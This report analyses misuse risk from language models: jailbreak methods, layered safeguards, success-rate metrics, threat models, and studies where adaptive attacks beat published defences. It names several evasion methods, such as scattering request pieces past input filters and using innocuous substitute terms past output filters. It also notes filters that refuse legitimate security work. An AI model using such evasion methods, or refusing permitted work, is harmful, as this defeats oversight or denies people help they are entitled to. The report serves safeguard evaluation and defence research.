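# Misuse Risk from Language Models and the Case for Testing Against Determined Attackers

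## Jailbreaks, safeguards and threat models

A large language model is a program that produces text and computer code in response to instructions in ordinary language, and it can also take actions when connected to other software. Misuse, the subject of this report, is the use of such a model by a person who intends harm, such as a fraudster who wants convincing messages or an intruder who wants code for breaking into a network. Models can also do harm by accident or by taking damaging actions that nobody asked for. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes the safeguards on the company's GPT-6 Astra model, treats unauthorised actions by the model and malicious users as separate routes to harm.

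A safeguard is any measure that keeps a model from helping with harm. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to help with a request its safeguards should block. Nobody has yet built safeguards that stop every jailbreak. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, goes further in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and calls full robustness probably impossible for any model. The debate is therefore about how hard a jailbreak is to find and who could find it.

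### How people reach a model

Most people use language models through a chat product. The developer runs the model on its own computers, and each user has an account. Software firms more often use a programming interface, which lets their own programs send text to the model and get text back. The developer can still filter traffic in both directions, but its customer is the firm, and it may not know who the end users are. OpenAI lets these firms attach an identifier to each end user's traffic so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the firm's other users.

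Some developers also sell fine-tuning, in which the customer supplies examples and the developer trains a copy of the model on them. Because the developer hosts the copy, it can inspect the examples and keep its filters and account rules in place, but the added training may still weaken the model's tendency to refuse. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters (the "weights") and run them privately, without the developer's filters, monitoring or bans. People whose requests a hosted model has refused can therefore try an open-weight model instead. The refusal training is the only one of these safeguards that remains in the downloaded model, and the user can try to remove it with further training.

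The same weights can therefore be well guarded by one route and lightly guarded by another. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company sells one model under two names: Claude Fable 5.1, with extra safeguards, for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser ones, for vetted people and organisations. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes access safeguards, which keep dangerous people away from a system, from system safeguards, which stop people with access from getting harmful behaviour out of it, and maintenance safeguards, which keep the other measures effective as new jailbreaks appear.

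### One request, layer by layer

Suppose someone with an ordinary account asks a hosted chat model to write ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. Anthropic lists ransomware among the uses its filters should always block.

Refusal training takes place before a user sends a request. The developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with safe responses, and the model then answers based on the whole conversation. It will usually refuse a plain request for ransomware, but training covers only some ways of asking. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compared a small open-weight model with a version that had received extra safety training on hostile prompts in natural language. When a second language model kept rewriting the harmful request, the extra training reduced the share of requests on which the attack succeeded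 within ten queries from 98% to 75%. But it raised the success rate from 36% to 67% for an attack that uses the model's own parameters to compute odd strings of characters. The researchers attribute this increase to a mismatch between the prompts used in training and the strings the attack produces.

A hosted service adds an input filter, usually a smaller model called a classifier, which scores the prompt before the main model answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a design in which researchers write out what is permitted and forbidden, generate training examples from that document, and train one classifier for prompts and another for answers. The input filter scores only the prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that attackers got past it by scattering pieces of a request through harmless-looking material for the main model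 to reassemble.

Filters also block harmless requests, and developers accept some of these errors on purpose. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably innocent, which it calls a safety margin. A harmful request then has to look very clearly safe to get through, but the classifiers also refuse some people doing legitimate security work.

A developer can monitor a model's internal computation while it writes an answer. One method uses activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes to produce each token (a word or piece of a word). A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights, adds them up, and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. In training, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's scores over consecutive tokens, because otherwise a single stray high score could cause a harmless conversation to be flagged.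 Probes add almost no computation, since the model computes the activations anyway. On Fable 5.1, a probe screens all traffic and passes anything related to cybersecurity to a full classifier. In its higher-risk settings, OpenAI uses activations to pause an answer before it reaches the user while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. A probe doesn't transfer from one model to the next, and like any classifier it can miss what its training examples didn't cover.

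Many models also write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI monitors this text on GPT-6 Astra, but the monitor is meant to detect when the model exceeds its user's instructions. It is of limited use against the ransomware request, because the user asked for the harm.

The output filter checks the answer as it appears and can cut it off partway. It can catch a harmful answer even if the user disguised the question. But Cunningham and colleagues found attackers evading it by having the model reply in substitute terms that looked innocent without the prompt. They responded with an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the prompt and answer together. Paid testers found 13 serious breaks in 695,000 queries against the older pair of filters, and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The second rate is about half the first, but the difference could be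 due to chance because the exchange classifier had only two breaks. It also took about 50% more compute to run.

If the person gets ransomware code anyway, or keeps trying, the provider can still act against their account. Account enforcement can respond to patterns over time, which a filter on a single message cannot do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes escalating responses that start with closer automated review and sometimes review by a person, followed by stricter refusals for that account, then suspension or a ban. Enforcement often comes after the misuse has happened, and it depends on identifying the person behind an account. OpenAI assumes in its planning that attackers will split work across sessions and accounts and will take over trusted users' accounts.

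Developers call the use of several layers of safeguards "defence in depth". The layers protect less when they fail on the same requests. If two filters each miss one harmful request in ten and their misses are unrelated, about one in a hundred gets past both, but if the same disguise fools both, one in ten still gets through. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers for this reason.

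### Universal jailbreaks and success rates

Jailbreaks vary widely in what they unlock. In Anthropic's classification, a minor jailbreak gets an answer from inside the safety margin, where harm is unlikely, and a narrow one unlocks some specific harmful behaviour. A universal jailbreak is reusable and works on most harmful requests in a domain. An attacker who has one can ask many questions without finding a new jailbreak each time, which matters for any project that takes many steps.

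A universal jailbreak is usually said to work on "most" questions, but researchers set different thresholds for "most". Cunningham and colleagues gave their testers eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it met at least half as many grading criteria as the answer of a model without safeguards. They describe universal jailbreaks as working on a majority of questions, but they record a "high-risk vulnerability" when an attack succeeds on more than five of the eight, and their headline standard requires fully detailed answers to all eight. On one version of their system, the testers found five high-risk vulnerabilities but no attack that met the headline standard, so a reader could fairly report either five universal jailbreaks or none.

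The commonest summary of a test is the attack success rate. For an attacker who is allowed *n* tries at each request, it is

attack success rate = (requests on which the attack succeeds within *n* tries) ÷ (all requests tested)

Some studies count single attempts instead of requests. OpenAI reports the same information as a defender's success rate, where the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts. These figures mean little without *n*, the kind of attack, and the standard for a harmful answer.

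Test results depend heavily on the kind of attack. A static attack is fixed in advance. OpenAI keeps a set of hostile prompts that attacker models wrote to get past GPT models. On the high-risk biology prompts in that set, GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3%, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 5.8%. OpenAI points out that this comparison favors the newer model, because the attackers designed the prompts to beat earlier ones. Static tests are repeatable and good at showing whether a developer has fixed old vulnerabilities, but they cannot show what an attacker would do after a refusal.

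To test a safeguard against determined attackers, a tester needs an adaptive attack, which is designed against a particular defence and revised based on how that defence responds. Anthropic runs an automated adaptive attacker against Fable 5.1. The attacker can call the model up to 400 times, is notified when a safeguard blocks it, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try a different approach.

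### Who the attacker is

Every such test relies on a threat model, which is a set of assumptions about who the attacker is and what they can do, even if no one has written it down. The AI Security Institute asks developers to document these and their other assumptions.

A threat model starts with the attacker's goal. For biology, OpenAI distinguishes a novice pursuing a known pathogen from an expert pursuing a new one, and the two would need quite different help. A threat model also covers what the attacker knows about the defence. OpenAI's internal testers could read the model's chain of thought and the company's safeguard policies, which made jailbreaks easier for them to find than for an outsider. The last part is the attacker's access to the model. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran an attack that uses a model's weights to compute strings that jailbreak it, so nobody can run the attack directly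 on a closed model. But an attacker can compute the strings on an open-weight model and then try them on another model. When the researchers did this with two open-weight models, one standing in for a closed target, the strings succeeded on 15% of requests.

An attacker's budget is the time, money, computing power, queries, accounts and skill they can use. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm that worked on Fable 5.1 for Anthropic, used roughly 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests. Persistence is the willingness to keep trying after failures. It can vary separately from budget, since a person with a free weekend but no patience will stop before using all the time they have. Persistence matters to OpenAI's safeguards in biology. OpenAI worries less about a single answer getting past them because it hypothesizes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps, and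 it relies on refusals, blocks and bans to create friction along the way.

In the attacks described so far, the attacker is the user. In prompt injection through planted text, a third party hides instructions in a web page or document. A model working for an innocent user reads them and may then leak that user's data or move their money. Banning the user's account would punish the victim rather than the attacker. OpenAI calls these attacks "indirect" prompt injection and tests them separately from jailbreaks. They are outside the scope of this report.

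### Two models with the same score

Ehghaghi and colleagues, who propose measuring attacks by the computing power they consume, give an example of how much a success rate can omit. Two models are asked for a defamatory article about a public figure. One complies at once, while the other refuses nine times and complies on the tenth try. If the test allows ten tries, the attack success rate is 100% for both models. If it allows only nine, the second model's rate is 0%, which makes it look perfectly safe even though it would comply on the next try.

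If a model refuses nine times and complies on the tenth, the value of the refusals depends on the threat model. A person acting on impulse may well give up after two or three, but the refusals will hardly slow a script that rewords the request automatically. A hosted service also has a record of the failed attempts. OpenAI's enforcement looks for repeated attempts, among other things, so the developer may get several chances to step in before the tenth. No one monitors attempts made on downloaded weights.

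In real tests, paid testers found no attack that fully answered all eight questions on one version of the Anthropic system, but expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the same version, with substantial effort and automated tools. Both findings are correct, but they rest on different assumptions about the attacker. There is no common rule for how much effort a test should assume an attacker will make when deciding whether a safeguard is good enough, and the question is disputed. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way even to judge whether such safeguards are effective.

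## The view that capability and reach raise the stakes

One view of how strong safeguards must be is that each weakness does more harm as models become more capable and more people use them, so developers have to keep lowering the failure rate just to hold the risk steady. For example, a jailbreak for a model that can break into a company's network unaided is worth far more to a criminal than one for a model that writes clumsy ransomware, even if it is no easier to find.

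### The argument as a product

The argument is easiest to check as a multiplication, done for one kind of misuse over one year:

expected harm = malicious attempts × chance that safeguards fail × chance that the help turns an attempt into a success × severity

An attempt here means one person's whole project, such as a break-in, however many messages it takes. Safeguards fail if the person gets past them at any point in the project. The third factor is the chance that the model's help turns a failure into a success, so an attacker who would have succeeded anyway adds nothing to it. Severity is the harm from one success, measured in money, lives or another suitable unit.

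Wider use mainly raises the number of attempts. If the share of users who mean harm stays the same, twice as many users will make twice as many attempts. Capability raises the third factor, because a better model can help an attacker through steps where they would have been stuck. It may also raise severity, if the attacker can now take on a bigger target. On this view, neither trend lowers the chance that safeguards fail, so developers have to lower it themselves, as fast as the other factors rise.

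Here is an example with invented numbers, holding severity constant so that the result is a count of harmful events.

| | Attempts a year | Safeguards fail | Help leads to success | Harmful events a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10,000 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| More attempts, better model | 20,000 | 1% | 1% | 2 |
| Safeguards catch up | 20,000 | 0.05% | 1% | 0.1 |

Initially, there is one harmful event a decade. If attempts double and the model's help becomes ten times as likely to lead to success, there will be two a year, even though the safeguards still fail 1% of the time. To return to one a decade, the developer must cut the failure rate twentyfold, to 0.05%. If severity also doubled, returning to the original expected harm would require a fortyfold cut.

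One reason people underrate the difference between failure rates of 1% and 0.05% is that the corresponding block rates, 99% and 99.95%, look almost the same. The lower failure rate is also much harder to verify. If a tester makes *n* independent attempts and none succeeds, the true failure rate is below roughly 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 attempts without a success, while showing that it is below 0.05% takes about 6,000. Even then, the result only holds for attempts that resemble the tester's own.

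### Early versions

Brundage, Avin and colleagues made a version of this argument in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), years before ChatGPT. They expected AI to reduce the human labour and expertise that attacks require. More people could then carry out a given attack, each could do it more often, and targets that had not been worth the trouble would become worth it. These are mostly predictions about the number of attempts. Brundage, Avin and colleagues also expected attacks that no human could manage alone, which bears more on the third factor and on severity.

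In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt examined why users could still get harmful answers from models such as GPT-4 after safety training. They proposed two causes. The first is that a model's training to be helpful and follow instructions can conflict with its training to refuse. The second is that safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than the general training that gives a model its abilities, so the model may be able to interpret a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it in that form. This second problem can get worse with capability, since a stronger model can interpret more of these forms. They concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, and that making models bigger would not achieve this by itself.

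Both works are dated. Brundage and colleagues were forecasting, and the attacks that got past GPT-4's safeguards are poor evidence about those on current models. But both works' claims about capability were specific enough to compare with later events.

### From apprentice tasks to a whole network

The growth in capability is well documented for cyberattacks, because the AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on them since 2023. It grades tasks by the experience a person would need, from under a year for an apprentice to more than ten years for an expert. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks in late 2023. Two years later the best models averaged 50%, and one had become the first to complete expert-level tasks. The tasks that models could finish unaided also grew longer, from ones that would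 take an expert under ten minutes in early 2023 to ones that would take over an hour by mid-2025.

The models of 2025 still could not complete long attacks. AISI also runs cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model has to carry out many steps in sequence. It published results for the first three of nine stages in one range. Models were getting better at the easiest of these stages but rarely succeeded at the other two, even when each stage was scored separately.

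By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed all of The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company. According to gentic.news, it succeeded in three of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten soon afterwards. The same outlet reported that Mythos Preview scored 68.6% on expert-level tasks and GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%. No model that AISI tested before 2025 could complete these tasks.

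The most recent result is in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1. Zero Energy is a simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike in The Last Ones, AISI planted no weak route for the models to find. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the design took five months, with help from the security firm SpecterOps and a review by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, with medians of 15.4 hours and $168. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released only in July, failed every time.

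AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team monitored the network or responded to the intrusion. The result therefore doesn't measure the chance that safeguards fail, and it bears on the third factor only for a company that doesn't react. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, so they began roughly where an attacker with an existing foothold would. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but less to navigate. However, AISI regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", because a model that completes a test might also have completed a harder one.

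The missing defenders look like the most important limitation. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation by a company that tests AI models, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on individual skills. Average success rose from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only from 51% to 52% in evasion. Irregular judged that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. An alert security team would force an attacker to evade detection, so the gain against a well-defended company is probably smaller than the Zero Energy result suggests. Many organisations have no such team, though, and the Zero Energy conditions are closer to their situation.

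$10,000 would pay for about 60 runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run. An attacker with that budget and a working jailbreak would not need to choose one target carefully, so a gain in capability can lead to more attempts even without more attackers.

### How much reach has added

OpenAI announced in February 2026 that ChatGPT had passed 900 million weekly users. By early December it had over 1.2 billion, more than 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news brief that cites Bloomberg. OpenAI had planned to reach a billion by the end of 2025 but was only about to get there in late July, according to *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026).

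These large numbers add less to the product than they might seem to. If malicious attempts grew in proportion to users, attempts through ChatGPT rose by about a third between February and December. OpenAI could offset that increase by cutting the failure rate by a quarter. The number of users can also grow at most about sevenfold, because roughly one person in seven already uses ChatGPT each week. The third factor can grow far more when a model starts out nearly useless to attackers, as in the invented example, where the factor starts at one in a thousand.

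The number of users is also a poor guide to the number of malicious attempts. Most people who use a chatbot will never try to break into anything, while a criminal group using automation can make thousands of attempts from a few accounts. According to NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. If that is right, attempts per attacker may matter more than the number of people with access.

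### When the factors depend on one another

Multiplying averages gives the right answer only if the factors are unrelated, and here they are not. Suppose that 1,000 of the original 10,000 attempts come from skilled attackers, and that only they get past the safeguards, one time in ten. The overall failure rate is still 1%. Suppose also that the model's help is useful only to skilled people and gives them an extra 1% chance of success. The average across all attempts is still 0.1%, but the expected number of harmful events is 1, not the 0.1 that multiplying the averages gives. If the help were useful only to novices, the expected number would be zero, because no novice would get it. Estimating the harm therefore requires knowing who gets through, since the product of the averages can be far too high or too low.

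Failures can also happen together. If there are ten attempts a year, a 1% failure rate might mean that each attempt has a 1% chance of getting through. It might instead mean a 1% chance each year that somebody publishes a universal jailbreak and all ten attempts get through. The expected harm is 0.1 events a year in both cases, but in the second case, ten harmful events happen in one year out of a hundred. Wide use makes such a year more likely, since more people are looking for jailbreaks and more people are ready to use one that leaks.

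Attackers can choose among models, so the product has to be worked out for each model and the results added up. For open-weight models, the chance that safeguards fail is close to 1, since AISI found that removing their trained refusals takes few resources. These models are only slightly less capable than closed ones. In July 2026, AISI reported that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the four-to-seven-month gap holds, an open-weight model with the cyber abilities of GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November 2026, would appear between about March and June 2027.

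A twentyfold improvement in one developer's safeguards can't prevent that, but it can give defenders time to prepare before dangerous capabilities become cheap and easy to get. AISI calls this period an "adaptation buffer". It helps only if defenders know what is coming and act on it.

### Defenders have the models too

A model that can find software flaws can help owners as well as intruders. If defenders made good enough use of this, the third factor could fall while capability rose, because attackers would face better-protected targets. There is some evidence that defenders are using AI this way. Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, said in November 2026 that AI was letting people find and fix vulnerabilities faster than ever, and that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand in a month. But he still warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents (Martin, 2026, *UK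 faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

Horne's colleague Dave Chismon argued in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers, and that automated defences would struggle to keep up. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were then issuing patches at record rates and that attacks had not risen comparably. Patches, however, protect only the organisations that install them. By late November the NCSC was seeing "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). This fits Chismon's argument, though a few months of incident reports can't settle it.

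Safeguards that block legitimate security work also hinder defenders. According to Thesis9, OpenAI therefore offers approved security users a more permissive version of GPT-6.2 through its Daybreak programme. So a developer that cuts the failure rate twentyfold by refusing more requests may also weaken the defence that keeps the third factor low, unless vetting works well.

Much of this may not apply to other kinds of misuse. Software owners can often fix a flaw within days of finding it, but nobody can immunize a population against a new pathogen that quickly.

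### Do more capable models refuse better?

The most hopeful objection is that capability might lower the failure rate, because a smarter model should be better at recognizing a disguised request. Xander Davies, who works on jailbreaks at AISI, recalled in a talk that people entering the field used to expect this. If it were true, the failure rate would fall as capability rose, and the stakes might not rise at all.

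AISI tested the idea with data from a public competition, run with the security company Gray Swan AI, in which people attacked a range of models. It compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions. A straight line fitted to the results had an R² of 0.097, meaning that capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies describes the trend as positive but not dramatic, and GPQA as a flawed measure of capability.

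A correlation across models from different companies is weak evidence about causes, since the companies differ in many other ways. Davies's comparison within a single model is more persuasive. His team needed about five hours to jailbreak it for requests about biological misuse, and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. The model's intelligence was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. Davies attributes the difference to the developer's decision to focus its safety work on biology.

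AISI compared two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a public jailbreak for the earlier model. Breaking the later one took more than seven hours, roughly forty times as long, and required a new universal jailbreak. AISI attributes such gains to the extra safety training, monitoring and jailbreak repair that several companies had added. It still found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. Time to a jailbreak is a rough measure, as Davies concedes, and a fortyfold increase does not mean that safeguards are forty times less likely to fail.

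A more capable model can even make a safeguard less effective. AISI raises the possibility that if a filter is a much weaker model than the one it guards, a user and the main model may be able to communicate in a language or encoding the filter can't follow. Wei and colleagues had a similar concern when they asked for safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model.

GPT-6 Astra is both more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and harder to jailbreak, which makes it an apparent counterexample. OpenAI reports that, on its own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%, so the failure rate fell nearly fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. That would be a substantial gain if it held against real attackers, though only a quarter of the cut in the invented example. OpenAI attributes the improvement to new training techniques for robustness, which fits AISI's finding about investment.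 But capability and training changed together, so the comparison can't separate their effects, and the extra capability may have helped the new training work.

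## The view that tests must assume an attacker who adapts and persists

GPT-6 Astra refuses most requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, but a person who gets a refusal can change the request and try again. Computer security has a long tradition of planning for such people. It led to the view that a test of a model's safeguards should assume an attacker who knows how the safeguards work, adapts to them and keeps trying after failures.

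### The enemy knows the system

The first part of that assumption is older than computers. In 1883, the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. The second, as given in Knowino's *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, was that a cipher must stay secure even if the enemy captures its method. Petitcolas's encyclopedia entry, also called *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, gives the modern version: security should rest only on the choice of key, and designers should treat everything else, including the algorithm, as public.

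Claude Shannon made the same assumption in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), and answered the objection that a codebreaker often doesn't know which system the other side is using. Shannon called the assumption "pessimistic and hence safe", and also realistic in the long run, because users must expect the enemy to discover their system eventually. He compared it to the assumption in game theory that the opponent finds out a player's strategy.

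This reasoning applies fairly well to the safeguards on a language model. The developer first trains the model, sets up the filters and releases the product, and attackers can then study it for as long as it is available. The developer has to stop every attempt, because an attacker needs only one to work. Unlike ciphers, though, most safeguards have no equivalent of a key. If an enemy learns a cipher's key, the users can restore security by switching to a new one, but when attackers learn what kind of disguise a filter misses, the developer has to retrain the filter.

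The order of moves also limits what a test can show. If *s*(*a*, *d*) is the success rate of attack *a* against defence *d*, a static test measures *s*(*a*₀, *d*) for an attack *a*₀ that the tester chose in advance. A determined attacker will look for the most successful attack available to them, and its success rate can't be lower than *s*(*a*₀, *d*). So a static test can show that a defence is weak but not that it is strong. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) uses static tests only to show weakness. It runs publicly circulating jailbreak prompts, without tailoring them, against several defences, on the grounds that a defence that fails against these is unlikely to withstand better attacks. An adaptive test gets closer to the highest possible success rate, although the tester may still have missed the best attack.

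### A small chance, many times over

Suppose that each try succeeds with chance *p* and that the tries are independent. All *n* of them fail with chance (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so

chance of at least one success in *n* tries = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Chance per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 500 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% |

A safeguard that stops 99% of attempts will probably fail against someone who makes 100 of them. To hold that person's chance of success to 1%, the developer needs a failure rate of about 0.01% per attempt. The estimate of expected harm is a product that includes the chance of safeguards failing at some point during a person's whole project. A developer who used the failure rate for single requests instead would understate the harm, possibly by a factor of 100.

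Repeated attempts also make it easy to inflate a success rate. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) criticized a published comparison in which a new attack scored 89% and an established one 31%. The new attack collected 392 answers to each request and submitted the most promising one for judging, while the established attack got only one answer. With 392 independent tries, a 1% chance of success per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

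Real tries are not independent, though, partly because some requests are more likely to succeed than others. If an attacker has 100 harmful requests and each has a 1% chance of success per try, 100 tries at each will succeed on about 63 of them. If one request always succeeds and the other 99 never do, the average success rate is still 1%, but the attacker will succeed on only one request, however many times they try. In general, the more the requests' chances of success differ, the more the formula overstates the gain from repetition.

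Chouldechova and colleagues saw this with Llama 2, an old open-weight model. They sent each of 160 plain requests 50 times, with the model set to give more random answers. For 83% of the requests, their judge counted at least one answer as a success. An earlier study, with one answer per request, had found a success rate of 31%. At 31% per try, the formula predicts success on practically all 160. The two figures come from different settings and judges, so the comparison is rough, but the shortfall is what one would expect if some requests almost never succeed. Many of the 160 requests were also barely harmful, such as one about the subscription model of adult websites. In another experiment, the average success rate for a single try could not have predicted the results over many tries. More randomness left that average at about 20% over most of the range, yet success within 49 tries rose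 because more requests went from practically no chance to a small one.

Attackers who learn from failed attempts are more likely to succeed. If an attacker's chance of success on each try starts at 0.1% and doubles after every 20 failures, the chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries is 46%, compared with 9.5% for an attacker who learns nothing.

Account bans push it down. If each try succeeds with chance *p* and each failure leads to a ban with chance *b*, then the chance of ever succeeding on that account is

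*p* ÷ (*p* + *b* − *pb*)

With *p* at 1% and *b* at 5%, this comes to 17%, no matter how patient the attacker is. Five unconnected accounts would bring it back up to 60%. Bans therefore make accounts, rather than tries, the attacker's scarce resource, as long as the provider can recognise a returning attacker. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) cites the risk of detection and the price of queries as reasons to cap the number of tries in tests.

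That reasoning doesn't apply to open-weight models. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) point out that when researchers test whether such a model resists harmful retraining, they usually limit the attacker to a fixed amount of training, but someone who has the weights can train for longer.

### What happened with image classifiers

Researchers had been through this before with programs that sort images into categories. An attacker alters an image so slightly that a person would not notice, and the program mislabels it. The problem was well defined, because the usual rules let the attacker change each pixel by only a small amount, such as 8/255 of its range, and anyone could check whether the label was right.

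Even so, researchers kept publishing defences that passed their own tests and then failed against somebody else's attack. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner documented this in 2018. Some of the defences only hid the gradient, which standard attacks use to choose which pixels to change. Those attacks then failed, but an attacker who found a way around the missing gradient could fool the classifier as easily as before. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues studied attacks tailored to newer defences. According to *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026), their work established that researchers must test a defence against an attacker who knows it and adapts to it.

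Researchers have not always applied this lesson. Carlini (2024), in *yet another broken defense*, describes a defence that a top computer security conference had just accepted. Changing one line of code reduced the defended classifier's accuracy to 0%. The defence's developers then proposed an extra component, but changing one more line broke that too.

### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) did the same kind of work on language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and published the paper at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They objected that people were testing defences with fixed lists of old attacks, or with general-purpose automated attacks that had small budgets and were not adjusted to the defence. They attacked each of 12 published defences with the methods they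 thought most likely to work.

Most of the 12 defences are against prompt injection through planted text. Nasr and colleagues tested only two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, against jailbreaks, so only those two results are direct evidence about jailbreaks. All 12 results are relevant to how to test a safeguard, because attackers search for prompt injections and jailbreaks in much the same way.

Every attack followed the same loop. The attacker proposes some inputs, scores the responses, keeps the promising inputs and uses them to propose better ones. There were four classes of search:

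- Gradient-based search uses the model's internal parameters to choose changes to the text. Nasr and colleagues used it only on RPO.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model to get higher scores. For each target it ran 32 sessions of five tries, and the attacking model had read the methods section of the paper describing the defence.
- Evolutionary search has a language model rewrite the most successful inputs so far. It could make up to 800 queries per scenario, but it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200.
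- Human attackers took part through an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

| Defence | How it works | Tested against | Success of automated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Added instructions | Injection | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Added instructions | Injection | 95% |
| RPO | Added instructions | Jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training on attacks | Jailbreaks | 100% |
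| StruQ | Training on attacks | Injection | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training on attacks | Injection | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filter | Injection | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | Injection | 94% |
| Model Armor | Filter | Injection | 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | Injection | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret check | Injection | Over 80% |
| MELON | Secret check | Injection | 95% |

The figures for the filters and the first two defences come from tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, and MELON's comes from tests with Llama 3.3 70B. Data Sentinel's figure is the model's accuracy on the task that the attacker substituted for the user's. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, such as 2% for MetaSecAlign on a static benchmark.

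"Above 90% for most" is a fair summary of that table, but the results depend on the underlying model. With GPT-5 Mini, evolutionary search succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a defence, and in between 47% and 81% with one of seven defences added. A fixed attack template scored 0% in all eight cases, so a test using only that template would have made GPT-5 Mini look perfectly safe even without a defence, and could not have shown which defences helped. I put more weight on this comparison than on the headline figure because it holds the model and the tasks constant and varies only the attacker.

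PIGuard held up best with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the system completed from 74% to 39%.

MELON relies on the attacker not knowing about a hidden prompt, so it provides a rough test of Kerckhoffs's principle. Evolutionary search succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defence and 95% of the time with full details. Secrecy therefore helped somewhat, but most attacks still worked.

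The evidence on Circuit Breakers, one of the two jailbreak defences, comes from more than one team. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites an earlier result by Schwinn and Geisler, who also reached a 100% attack success rate after making three changes to the attack that the defence's developers had used in their own tests. Their attack requires access to the model's weights.

As a group, people did even better than programs. Contestants beat every challenge, and on 29 scenarios that evolutionary search also attempted, they collectively succeeded on all of them while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favors people because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario, while the search ran only once. Of the three contestants who tried all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

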